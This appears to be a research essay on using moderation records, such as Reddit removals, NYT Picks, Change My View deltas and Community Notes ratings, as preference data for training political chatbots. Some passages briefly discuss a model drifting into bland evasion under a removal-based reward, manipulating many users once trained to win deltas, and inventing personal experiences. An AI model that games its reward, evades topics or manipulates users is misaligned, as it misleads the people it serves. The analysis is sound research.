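Reddit blanks the text of removed comments, so for *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) copied comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones were gone. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they recovered 4.6 million removed comments. They excluded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete everything beneath an offending comment. They eventually kept 2.8 million comments from the 100 subreddits with the most removals.

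For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. The average F1 score was 71.4 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed, with recall, the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged. The score would be lower in ordinary use, because moderators remove far fewer comments than they leave up. If a classifier with precision and recall of 71.4 per cent on balanced data checked 1,000 comments, 50 of which moderators would remove, it would catch about 36 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 270 others.

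Chandrasekharan and colleagues then ran every classifier on every removed comment to estimate what each subreddit would have done with it. Three people read samples of the comments on which classifiers agreed and identified the norms those comments violated. They found eight norms that almost all the subreddits shared, 21 shared by groups of subreddits, and 15 specific to a single subreddit. Racist abuse and personal attacks were unwelcome nearly everywhere. AskScience was unusual in rejecting theories that people half remembered from high school.

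One of the eight shared norms was political. Moderators removed "opposing" views about Donald Trump, which meant support for him in some subreddits and criticism in others. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) released the removed comments, with more than 40,000 labelled by norm, including this one. They say moderators remove such comments because they derail discussion. The 2018 study's sample comment is a crude insult to Trump supporters, so moderators may also have removed some of these comments for incivility. Training on the pooled removals could still teach a model that some opinions about Trump, or any discussion of him, are misconduct.

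Norms differed between groups of subreddits, so what an assistant learns from removed comments may depend on which communities they come from. Change My View, NeutralPolitics and PoliticalDiscussion were among 22 mostly strict subreddits that removed jokes, small talk and bare personal reactions. Another group of 43, including politics, The_Donald and hillaryclinton, appeared to discourage hedging, criticism of other users' opinions, and links to Wikipedia or other websites in support of an argument. An assistant trained on removals from that group might learn to make confident assertions without sources. These findings are tentative because they rest on classifiers' predictions and about ten comments per topic. The readers also could not identify a norm behind 32 of the 100 topics.

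*Crossmod* (2019) turned the approach into a tool for moderators. Its developers first interviewed 11 moderators from ten subreddits, then combined many classifiers trained on past decisions from different communities. They tested the tool in a controlled simulation of live conversations from two large subreddits. *MoMoE* (2025) also combines several models across communities, and adds explanations so human moderators can check its recommendations.

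These removal records did not include the moderators' reasons. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) built the NormVio dataset by searching for replies in which a moderator cited a rule by number or quoted its text. They recovered about 20,000 removed comments from more than 3,200 subreddits. They matched each comment with up to two unmoderated conversations of similar length under the same post, which gave about 32,000 unmoderated conversations. NormVio is therefore close to a set of preference pairs, although Park and colleagues used it to train classifiers.

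The best model achieved an average F1 score of 78.64 per cent across nine types of rule, about 50 per cent higher than methods that ignored context. Adding the subreddit's name to the input helped considerably. Only 55 per cent of the removals were for incivility or hate speech, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, missed 42 per cent of all violations. Context also affected which rule moderators cited. In a subreddit for the game World of Warcraft, a moderator cited the civility rule when removing a comment that called someone a "stupid idiot", because the subreddit had no separate rule against harassment and its civility rule covered both.

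### Which comments count as acceptable

Training needs examples of good conduct as well as bad, and most of these datasets use comments that stayed up as the good examples. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers assumed that 600 posts obeyed the rules because they were popular. But a comment can survive because no moderator saw it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed only one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones. Survival is therefore particularly weak evidence that a comment on a political topic met the community's standards.

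Explicit approvals are better evidence of what a community permits, and approved comments differ greatly from unreviewed ones. Samory compared the two in 49 subreddits. Approved comments resembled removed comments more than unreviewed ones, and often contained sarcasm, swearing or heated arguments about race, gender and ideology. Classifiers trained on removed and unreviewed comments would have deleted more than half of what moderators approved. In political training data, this mistake could teach an assistant to avoid subjects and strong opinions that communities permit. Pairs of removed and approved comments are harder to learn from, but they show more precisely what a community allows.

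Some removals are mistakes too. Alipour and colleagues found that in about one case in seven, two or more moderators, counting bots, made contradictory decisions. In 87 per cent of these cases a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. One bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". A developer can use the final decision as the label, as Alipour and colleagues did, but this does not correct mistakes that no human reviewed.

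Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average served 51 days longer than that colleague, which suggests that experience plays some part. Other disputes come from real uncertainty, such as whether a comment is trolling. *Venire* (2024) presents a model trained on log data to predict where moderators will disagree, so that a panel can review those cases. A developer could use similar predictions to give contested removals less weight, which would preserve some of the disagreement that ordinary preference training discards.

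### From rules to principles

Written principles avoid noisy labels, but a community's rules can poorly describe what its moderators enforce. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that about half of all subreddits have no explicit rules, and that many of the norms they found do not appear in any published guidelines. Park and colleagues found that moderators rarely enforce most of the rules that do exist. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tries to extract moderators' unwritten criteria from their decisions, and a developer could then use those criteria as principles.

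Models also often do poorly at applying the rules they are given. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, a subreddit's name, description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and about 0.51 on those where they had disagreed. Guessing would score about 0.5. The models did not see the surrounding conversation, which probably made some cases impossible to judge.

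Past decisions may work better than rules alone. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that classifies a new case by a vote among similar earlier cases, with no training. On comments from three subreddits, including the left-wing ChapoTrapHouse, its precision was 87 to 90 per cent and its recall 90 to 92 per cent. A language model shown a few examples reached 65 to 71 per cent on both measures. The data and labels differ from those of Alipour and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a moderation record can be useful as precedent even if a developer never trains on it.

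### A removal sets only a minimum

Even a perfectly accurate record of removals would leave most of the problem unsolved, because it wouldn't show which of the permitted replies were better. Suppose three more replies to the minimum wage post stay up. One fairly summarises the evidence on both sides, another makes a polite but one-sided case, and the last just says "I disagree". None of them broke a rule, so all three have the same label in the record. A reward model trained on removals would give them similar scores, and reinforcement learning with those scores would do little to make the fair summary more likely than the others.

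Most comparisons between a modern chatbot's answers are of this kind, because chatbots seldom insult anyone. The political complaints about them concern slant, omission and evasion. A civility rule would not have stopped Alibaba's model from giving only the abolitionist case when asked about the death penalty. A classifier trained on moderation records also cannot learn a norm that nobody has violated, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out, and some of a chatbot's typical faults, such as a vague answer that lists "perspectives" without explaining any, are probably rare among people arguing on forums.

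Training a model harder to avoid predicted removal could make its answers worse. If the reward keeps rising as the predicted risk falls, the model will drift towards whatever moderators remove least often, which may be bland text that avoids Trump and guns. A safer design would penalise answers only when the risk exceeds a threshold, and rank the rest using another source of judgements. Strict communities set a higher minimum, since their moderators may remove unsupported opinions as well as insults, but their records still do not show which of the remaining comments is best.

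### Ranking replies by how typical they are

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a way to rank comments without votes or paid raters. They reason that replies a community accepts tend to resemble each other, so a new reply that closely resembles accepted replies in similar conversations is probably a good fit. Acceptance includes surviving moderation, drawing engagement and becoming part of the discussion.

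The method first uses a language model to convert each conversation and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Given a new conversation, it finds the 150 most similar earlier ones and collects their accepted replies. It then scores a candidate reply by its distance, d, from each of those:

score = log of the average of exp(−d² / 2σ²)

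The constant σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1 and three accepted replies, a candidate at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 from those replies has an average influence of 0.70, while one at distances 2, 2 and 3 has an average of 0.09. The first candidate lies in a denser region, so it becomes the chosen answer in a pair and the second becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation can then train a language model on these pairs as if people had labelled them.

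Gerard and Volkova tested the scores on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They name five subreddits in their description but report results for seven, including Change My View. The denser reply also had more votes in 57 to 72 per cent of pairs, depending on the subreddit. On Change My View, this was true of 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 68 per cent accuracy for a reward model trained on the votes themselves. A version that ignored the conversation's context scored 57 per cent there, within the margin of error. The method worked better where the votes were more lopsided, and language models trained on its pairs achieved much of the accuracy of models trained on the real preferences.

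This test is weaker evidence about acceptance than it might seem. The correct answers came from votes, so the experiment did not check whether density predicts what moderators remove. The pool of reference replies also included both the preferred and the less preferred reply from each training pair. The method measured how typical a reply was of its setting, which modestly predicted its popularity.

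Typicality is a doubtful goal for a political forum. If most members share a position, replies that defend it will probably cluster together, and a careful dissenting reply may score badly for being unusual. Gerard and Volkova also applied the method to eating disorder support groups and to communities documenting a conflict on the Russian network VK. On the VK data, language models acting as judges preferred the method's replies to those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model 81 per cent of the time, and to those of a model simply trained on the community's posts 55 per cent of the time. The judging criteria were relevance and authenticity, so a reply could win by sounding like the community, even if an opponent would have found it unfair.

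Gerard and Volkova themselves warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent. Replies that persist reflect the preferences of active members and the power of those who run the forum, but not the views of people who only read or who left. They consider the method unsuitable for aligning general-purpose models and say that polarised communities still need explicit human supervision. Their advice implies that a developer should not use the method to decide how a public chatbot discusses politics.

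### Wikipedia's neutrality edits

Wikipedia's records do contain comparisons between texts that might both have remained online. When an editor rewrites a sentence to meet the "neutral point of view" policy, the page history keeps both versions. The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, published in 2020, collects such pairs from a crawl of about 424,000 revisions. In one case the editor only deleted the word "unfortunately". A developer can use the new version as the chosen answer and the old one as the rejected answer. Like the two replies about the minimum wage, the versions share a subject and most of their content, so they differ mainly in wording. The corpus does not cover the policy's requirements beyond wording, such as giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

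Models can learn something from these pairs. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) report in *Seeing Like an AI* that the corpus's creators trained a model that reproduced the editor's version 46 per cent of the time when a single word had caused the bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues wanted to know whether general-purpose models could do the same task with only the written policy instead of such training.

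Researchers asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label sentences as biased or neutral. The best accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Supplying Wikipedia's policy or ten examples made no significant difference to accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled too many sentences as biased and Mistral-Medium too few, which suggests that each model applied its own standard of neutrality despite the instructions. The models often based their labels on single words. They marked one sentence as biased because it contained "hypocrite", although it accurately reported what an advertisement had called Barack Obama.

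GPT-4 did better at rewriting sentences that an editor had already identified as biased. It removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 per cent of its own removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, and added more than it deleted. In one version of the test, GPT-4 critiqued each sentence against the policy before revising it, as in constitutional AI. It then removed more of the words that editors had removed, but also made more unnecessary changes. Newer models may do better, but in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) editors still complained of promotional language and an overly positive tone that they had to neutralise.

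In a rare direct comparison of a community's judgements with those of crowd raters, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 people recruited online a biased sentence and two rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, without revealing which was which. The raters chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70 per cent of the time and tended to find it more fluent. Training a model on the raters' choices would therefore reward extensive rewriting, while training it on the editors' changes would reward small deletions.

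Experienced editors are not always right. GPT-4's smoother prose may have influenced the raters, but Ashkinaze and colleagues thought GPT-4 sometimes followed the policy more faithfully than the editor had. For example, where the original text said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor wrote "treats", which is a stronger claim, and GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". A model trained on the editor's version would learn to prefer the less neutral sentence.

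## Quality nominations as training data

Quality nominations identify the comments that members or editors most admire. Nominators often explain what was good about a comment, which they can't do with an upvote. Developers can train a language model to imitate nominated comments, much as they train it on example conversations at the start of post-training. They can also use a nominated comment as the chosen answer in a preference pair, but then they need to find a worse comment to use as the rejected answer.

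### Finding a worse comment

Most good comments never receive a nomination, so the lack of one is weak evidence of poor quality. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 comments on a news site deserve highlighting, and editors have time to highlight 25 of them. Of the other 975, 175 are just as good. A developer who pairs each highlighted comment with a rejected one drawn at random from the rest will therefore reject an equally good comment 18 per cent of the time. Those pairs add noise to the reward model's training data, but in the other 82 per cent the highlighted comment is the better one.

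*Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) avoided the problem by taking its bad examples from another site. The good examples were 15,079 comments that New York Times moderators had highlighted as "NYT Picks", and the bad examples were 15,950 Yahoo News comments that annotators had judged unconstructive. This introduced other differences between the two sets. The good comments averaged 132 words and the bad ones 47, and a classifier might learn only to tell the two sites apart.

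They therefore tested their classifiers on 1,121 comments from a Canadian newspaper, the Globe and Mail, which crowd raters had labelled constructive or not. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.84, and one that used only length measures scored 0.79. Picks still made better training data than Yahoo comments alone, which gave a score of 0.71. But a reward model trained this way might learn little more than to prefer longer comments, a bias that crowd ratings already have.

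Another solution is to pay people to label both good and bad comments. *SMTCE* (2022), a set of Vietnamese language tests, includes 10,000 news comments labelled for constructiveness. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), trained coders labelled English and Danish texts for constructiveness, hate and agreement separately, so a text could be both hateful and constructive. They counted an accusation of racism as constructive only if it gave reasons.

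Such labels provide explicit bad examples and separate agreement from quality, but they are not a community's own judgements, because whoever writes the codebook decides what "constructive" means. In the English and Danish corpus, the definition includes disapproving of hateful behaviour and siding with its victims. That suits research on hate speech, but in a dispute over immigration the two sides may disagree about what is hateful.

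### Deltas on Change My View

Change My View supplies both halves of a training pair. A member posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, others argue against it, and the poster awards a delta to each comment that changes their view, explaining how and why. *ARGUS* (2026) counts 11,643 deltas in threads from January 2013 to August 2015, or 0.57 per post. The forum had about 211,000 subscribers near the end of that period and more than three million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), so the full record of deltas is probably much larger.

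Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, matched each line of argument that won a delta with the most similar one in the same discussion that did not. They measured similarity as the share of distinct words in two opening replies that appeared in both. They left out openings of fewer than 50 words, which were often just questions. They required each discussion to have at least ten challengers, and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen enough of the competing arguments. This produced 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

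In one discussion, the poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed if they aren't reckless. One commenter asked who would define recklessness and how insurers would settle claims. The delta went to another commenter, who described a driver at 65 miles an hour coming up fast behind one at 40 and explained that speed limits help drivers know what to expect from each other.

Both replies opposed the poster, so comparing them largely controls for their position, as does comparing removed and surviving replies that take the same side. The control is imperfect because critics can attack a moderate tax proposal from the left or the right. Still, the judgement comes from someone who started on the other side of the argument, which is not true of most upvotes.

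Always choosing the longer opening reply identified the winner in about 60 per cent of the test pairs. A model that compared each reply's wording with the original post's was right about 65 per cent of the time, and did nearly as well when Tan and colleagues cut both replies to the same length. Successful replies used more content words that the poster had not used, which may mean they introduced new information or a new angle. They also contained more links and calmer language. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features changed the poster's mind.

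In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. But order of entry alone predicted the winner in only 54 per cent of the matched pairs used for training, so the matching seems to have removed most of this advantage.

The delta symbol is imprecise. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who modify it and those who merely concede a good point, and all three may give the same delta. A developer could use the posters' explanations to tell these cases apart. According to the paper, polarising political topics are also under-represented on the forum, so a large collection of deltas may contain few on the subjects where chatbots draw the most complaints.

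### Picks at the New York Times

The moderators who choose NYT Picks look for the "most interesting or thoughtful" comments. They also try to represent a range of views, and they consider where a reader lives. In *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, Wang and Diakopoulos collected 13.2 million comments that the newspaper published between 2007 and 2015, of which 326,901 (2.5 per cent) were Picks. Four fifths of the articles had no Picks, so a developer who pairs each Pick with a rejected comment should take both from the same article.

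Editors and readers reward somewhat different things. *Making the Pick*, by He, Gu and colleagues, compares 19,727 Picks with comments that editors passed over but readers recommended or answered unusually often. The data covers 615,087 comments from 2019, all on articles with at least one Pick. Of the Picks, 48 per cent had at least 90 words, compared with 31 per cent of the comparison comments. Picks were closer to the subject of the article and less often toxic. They were also more often strongly positive or strongly negative in tone, so editors were not simply choosing bland comments.

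Comments that mentioned ethnicity were less likely to be Picks than readers' favourites. If this result held up, it would be worrying in political training data, because a reward model could learn from it to avoid the subject. The evidence is weak, however, because He and colleagues examined 118 features of language and some would differ by chance. They also found that editors' criteria varied between sections of the newspaper, so pooling all the Picks would mix several standards.

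Crowd raters broadly shared the editors' judgement when they knew the editors' criteria. Wang and Diakopoulos described the Times's idea of a good comment to 177 crowd raters, who then rated 100 Picks and 100 other comments from one to five. Picks averaged 3.80 and the others 3.10. The raters had to explain each score, and the researchers discarded 347 ratings, some because they were rushed and others because the explanation was irrelevant or partisan, such as "uninformed liberal". A developer who takes similar care could probably buy judgements resembling the editors', but a collection as large as the Times's would be expensive.

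Highlighting comments might also change how people write. If commenters learned to imitate past Picks, a model trained on later Picks would learn an increasingly narrow style. Wang and Diakopoulos used a model to estimate how likely each comment was to be a Pick. After a commenter's first Pick, the median estimate rose from 0.353 to 0.363, then returned to its starting level by the sixth comment. Similar commenters who received no Pick scored slightly lower over the same period.

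*The Impact of Featuring Comments in Online Discussions* (Waterschoot, van den Hemel and van den Bosch, 2024) found no significant improvement on the Dutch news site NU.nl when it compared 143 discussions in which moderators featured comments with 66 in which they did not. The discussions with featured comments did last longer, averaging 207 further comments against 126. Neither study assigned the highlights at random, but together they suggest that commenters do not adapt much to editors' choices.

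Picks can come only from articles that are open to comments. The Times opened more articles after it introduced AI-assisted moderation, but Rajadesingan's *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* found a smaller increase for contentious social issues than for soft news. Newer Picks may therefore accumulate more slowly on the contentious topics where a developer most needs them.

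### Nominations by members

On Slashdot, a technology news site, ordinary readers take turns as moderators. Its founder, CmdrTaco (1999), explains in *Slashdot Moderation* that the software chooses regular readers in good standing and gives each a few points. Each point raises or lowers a comment's score by one, on a scale from −1 to 5. Points expire after three days so that moderators cannot save them to sway discussion of a particular subject, and nobody may both moderate and post in the same discussion. Moderators also may not raise a comment's score because they agree with it or lower it because they disagree.

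Slashdot moderators must give a reason for each point by choosing a label such as "Insightful", "Funny" or "Troll". According to the site's *Moderation and Metamoderation*, an "Informative" comment might fill in "The Other Side" of an argument. A developer could therefore train on informative comments and leave out the jokes, which is impossible with Reddit's votes.

Other members then rate individual moderation decisions as fair or unfair, a process called meta-moderation. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of logs from 2003, with 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and almost 1.6 million meta-moderations. The meta-moderators agreed with 94 per cent of decisions to raise a score but only 77 per cent of decisions to lower one. Moderators reversed fewer than half of the decisions that most meta-moderators considered unfair, so comments' final scores often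 still reflected those decisions. A developer would do better to use the individual decisions, without those that meta-moderators rejected, than the final scores.

High agreement does not show that the labels are reliable. Slashdot tells meta-moderators to rate a decision as fair even if they would have chosen "Informative" over "Insightful", because both add a point. A missing label also does not mean that a comment was ordinary. Moderators rated 59 per cent of comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7 per cent in the last fifth, so unrated late comments make poor negative examples.

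The Motte, a forum for arguing about politics and culture that began on Reddit, has a simpler system. Members nominate a post by clicking the same button they use to report rule violations and choosing "Actually A Quality Contribution!" A moderator then picks from the nominations for a *Quality Contributions Roundup*, which showcases interesting and well-written posts. A member's guide, *So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year…*, explains that the moderator in charge treats selection as a reward for contributing to the community, not as a mark of accuracy. Moderators may select posts they disagree with, and insults usually disqualify a post.

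Most selections come from a weekly thread on the culture war, so they cover the right subjects for political training. But the forum's weekly threads receive only somewhat more than a thousand posts each, and the roundups include only some of them, so even several years of roundups would contain far fewer examples than the Times's Picks. The selections also depend heavily on one person's taste. Another moderator, commenting on the guide, said he almost never looked at the nominations and believed that a single colleague handled them all.

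### Crowd raters compare delta winners with a chatbot

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) asked crowd raters to compare delta-winning comments with chatbot replies. They took 100 social and political posts from Change My View, each with a delta-winning comment, and had GPT-3.5 reply to each post after telling it that it had one chance to change the poster's view. Three of the 40 raters, all US residents, judged each case. They said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, and then which reply was more likely to change the poster's mind.

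The majority chose GPT-3.5's reply in 83 of the 100 cases. The results below show how this choice related to the raters' own views.

| Reply that raters agreed with | Cases | Chose the delta winner | Chose GPT-3.5's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Only the delta winner | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Only GPT-3.5's reply | 33 | 2 | 31 |

When raters agreed with only one reply, they usually chose it as the more persuasive, which suggests that their opinions influenced their judgement. But opinions cannot explain the whole result, because when raters agreed with both replies or neither, they still chose GPT-3.5's in 84 per cent of cases.

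The chatbot's style may explain some of this. In a larger analysis of the forum, Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers to detect what each comment was doing socially, such as sharing knowledge or expressing trust. Delta winners had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments. Nearly all the chatbots' replies expressed trust, often with an opening like "I understand your perspective", which was uncommon among delta winners. The replies also conveyed knowledge less often than delta winners did. However, raters preferred GPT-3.5 by similar margins whether the human comment relied on knowledge or trust, so it is unclear from the experiment what they liked.

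The 83 per cent figure does not measure how often crowd raters disagree with the community. The original posters chose among human comments and never saw GPT-3.5's replies, which some of them might also have preferred. The raters were also guessing what would persuade a stranger, while the posters reported what had persuaded them. To test disagreement directly, researchers could show raters a comment that won a delta and a similar one that did not, as in Tan and colleagues' pairs, and count how often the raters picked the winner.

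The result is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences and the raters may have shared the tastes of the people who supplied them. The same weakness applies to Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that raters preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those of Wikipedia editors. By contrast, when Wang and Diakopoulos gave crowd raters only human comments, the raters sided with the editors on average. The gap between crowd and community may therefore be widest when a chatbot wrote one of the texts, as is usual in preference training.

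### Whether to reward persuasion

A delta records that a comment changed someone's mind, whether or not the change was for the better. A misleading statistic can win one if the poster doesn't check it. Other forum members can see the exchange and object, but a chatbot talks privately with a very large number of people, most of whom have not asked anyone to change their view. A model trained to win deltas could push many of them in the same direction.

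The risk depends on how a developer uses the deltas. A model trained to imitate delta winners will learn to argue against whatever the user believes. Training on preference pairs does not directly teach the model to disagree, because the chosen and rejected replies both oppose the post, but it does teach the model which kind of opposition works. A developer could use the posters' explanations to keep deltas in which the poster reports learning a fact or noticing an exception, and drop those in which the poster was simply moved. This would favour informative replies, although someone would still have to check the facts.

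Avoiding deltas would not by itself prevent a chatbot from being persuasive. GPT-3.5 had ordinary preference training, and raters still expected it to be more persuasive than people who had changed a real person's mind. Dönmez and Falenska also cite an experiment in which likely voters changed their opinions after talking to a language model that nobody had told to persuade them. In another experiment they cite, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent. Many people would welcome that kind of persuasion because the evidence supports what the model says. A developer can't justify persuasion about abortion in the same way, because that dispute is mainly about values.

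The objection mostly doesn't apply to Picks and members' nominations, because a comment can earn either without changing anyone's mind. But some of the qualities they reward suit a columnist better than a political assistant. Kolhatkar and Taboada cite an earlier analysis in which Picks scored highly for personal experience, and The Motte's guide recommends personal stories and warns above all against being boring. A chatbot has no personal experiences to draw on, so one that imitates such comments may invent them. An accurate summary of a familiar debate may also be dull but just as useful.

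The Times's aim of representing a range of views is closer to what a political assistant needs, but it applies to the Picks as a group. Under an article on rent control, an editor can represent both sides by highlighting a landlord's case against it and a tenant's case for it. A reward model scores each text separately, so it would learn to score both one-sided comments highly but wouldn't learn to reward the balance between them. A developer could recover some of that balance by rewarding answers that cover the main arguments from all the Picks under an article.

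## How bridging-based ranking scores a contribution

Bridging-based ranking scores a contribution higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. None of the records described so far shows whether a contribution's likely opponents, as a group, approved of it. Even a delta records only one opponent's judgment.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They contrast it with the engagement-based ranking of most social media feeds, which favours posts likely to attract clicks, replies and shares. Such a feed may show a user a post because similar users liked it, whatever everyone else thought. A bridging system would rank a post that opposing camps both liked above one that a single camp loved. Ovadya and Thorburn want people to argue with more understanding of each other, and they stress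 that they do not aim to eliminate conflict or make everyone believe the same things.

Designers usually turn this aim into a measure called diverse approval, which ranks items by how well they do with groups that would normally disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that designers can choose the groups in advance or learn them from data. A designer who chose in advance might ask people whether they are Democrats or Republicans, while Community Notes infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone.

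### The model behind the score

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, on what was then Twitter, with a simple rule that 84 per cent of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced it. Contributors now rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then predicts each rating, r, as a sum:

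r = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The letter u stands for the rater and n for the note. The first term, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The term i_u is the rater's leniency, which is positive for someone who approves of more notes than most. The rater factor, f_u, represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor, f_n, represents the viewpoint the note appeals to. The product of these two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

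The method, called matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. A film service uses the product of the factors to see which films suit which viewer, whereas Community Notes estimates that product in order to remove it and scores the note on what is left.

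A note can reach helpful status if its intercept is at least 0.40. In the 2022 version, an intercept of −0.08 or lower marked it "not helpful", and anything between meant "needs more ratings". Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that the note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This limit blocks strongly one-sided notes even if their intercepts are high enough. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, Selvam and colleagues count 7.9 per cent as helpful, 4.0 per cent as not helpful and 88.1 per cent as still needing ratings.

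X's full system also includes separate models for some topics and groups of users, and checks for coordinated rating. Meta also uses matrix factorisation for its version of Community Notes. Its *Community Notes* page gives users the same basic rule, that people who disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful.

### How the algorithm infers viewpoints

Suppose Ana and Ben approve of a note correcting a Republican senator and reject one correcting a Democrat, while Carla and Dan do the opposite. If every factor is zero and the four are equally lenient, the model predicts the same rating from all of them for each note, so some of its predictions will be wrong. It can reduce these errors by giving Ana, Ben and the first note positive factors, and Carla, Dan and the second note negative ones. Over millions of ratings, the same process places raters who judge notes alike close together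 on a line and those who judge them differently far apart.

The algorithm uses no information about senators or parties. Jay Baxter, an engineer who led work on it, says in the interview *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues) that the axis is "purely based on people's voting histories". The signs of the factors are also arbitrary. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that reversing the sign of every factor leaves all the products, and so all the predictions, unchanged.

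The axis on X looks political. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in 13 countries that found X's factor correlates with independent measures of left and right, and partly with hostility to elites. The axis reflects what X's raters argue over. On a forum whose members mostly argued about religion, the algorithm would probably find a religious axis, and a high score would be weak evidence that the left and the right both approved.

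### Two notes with the same approval

Suppose twelve people rate two notes. Ten raters have a factor of −0.5, two have a factor of +0.5, and μ + i_u is 0.4 for all twelve. All ten raters in the larger group rate Note A helpful, but neither rater in the smaller group does. Eight raters in the larger group and both in the smaller group rate Note B helpful. Each note therefore has ten helpful ratings out of twelve, or 83 per cent.

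Leaving aside for now the penalties that the real algorithm applies, the model can match each group's average rating exactly. For note A, this requires:

0.4 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n = 1 (the larger group)

0.4 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n = 0 (the smaller group)

Adding the two equations cancels the viewpoint term and leaves 0.8 + 2 × i_n = 1, so the intercept is 0.1 and the note factor is −1. Note B, whose right-hand sides are 0.8 and 1, has an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.2, and is the only note that passes.

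These equations do not include the size of the groups. If another hundred people with a factor of −0.5 rated note A helpful, its approval would rise to 98 per cent, enough for Birdwatch's original rule to accept it, but its intercept would still be 0.1.

Suppose a third note has ten raters on each side. All ten on one side find it helpful, but only seven on the other do. Its intercept is 0.45, so it passes although one side clearly likes it more. With raters at −0.5 and +0.5, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.4, so it estimates how an audience drawn equally from both sides would judge the note. In this example a note passes if the average is at least 80 per cent, so 60 per cent approval on one side is enough if everyone on the other side approves.

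The limit on the note factor makes no difference to the third note, whose factor is −0.3 if the unanimous side is the negative one. It can matter when the raters are closer to the centre, because the same gap in approval moves the note factor further from zero when the two sides usually disagree only mildly. If raters with factors of −0.3 and +0.3 approved a note at rates of 100 and 64 per cent respectively, the intercept would be 0.42, but the note would fail because its factor would be −0.6.

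Averaging also means the intercept can rank two answers in the opposite order from Stray's maximum equal approval. An answer approved by half of each side gets an intercept of 0.10, while one approved by 85 per cent of one side and 25 per cent of the other gets 0.15. This would matter to a developer who used the intercept to rank answers, but it matters little to X, since neither answer would reach 0.40.

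### Why notes with few ratings score low

The real algorithm chooses its numbers by making the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × sum of squared intercepts + 0.03 × sum of squared factors

The last two terms are penalties, a technique called regularisation. They pull every intercept and factor towards zero unless the ratings justify a larger value. Goyal, Arora and Goel show the effect on a note's score when the factors are held fixed:

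i_n = sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + λ)

An adjusted rating is a rating minus the viewpoint term, the rater's leniency and μ, and λ is the penalty weight. Because λ stays fixed as ratings accumulate, it shrinks scores toward zero most for notes with few ratings. Suppose raters with no viewpoint effect give a note four "helpful" ratings and one "somewhat helpful". With μ + i_u at 0.4 again, the adjusted ratings add up to 2.5. With λ = 0.15, the score is 2.5 / 5.15, or 0.49. Fifty ratings in the same proportions would give 0.50.

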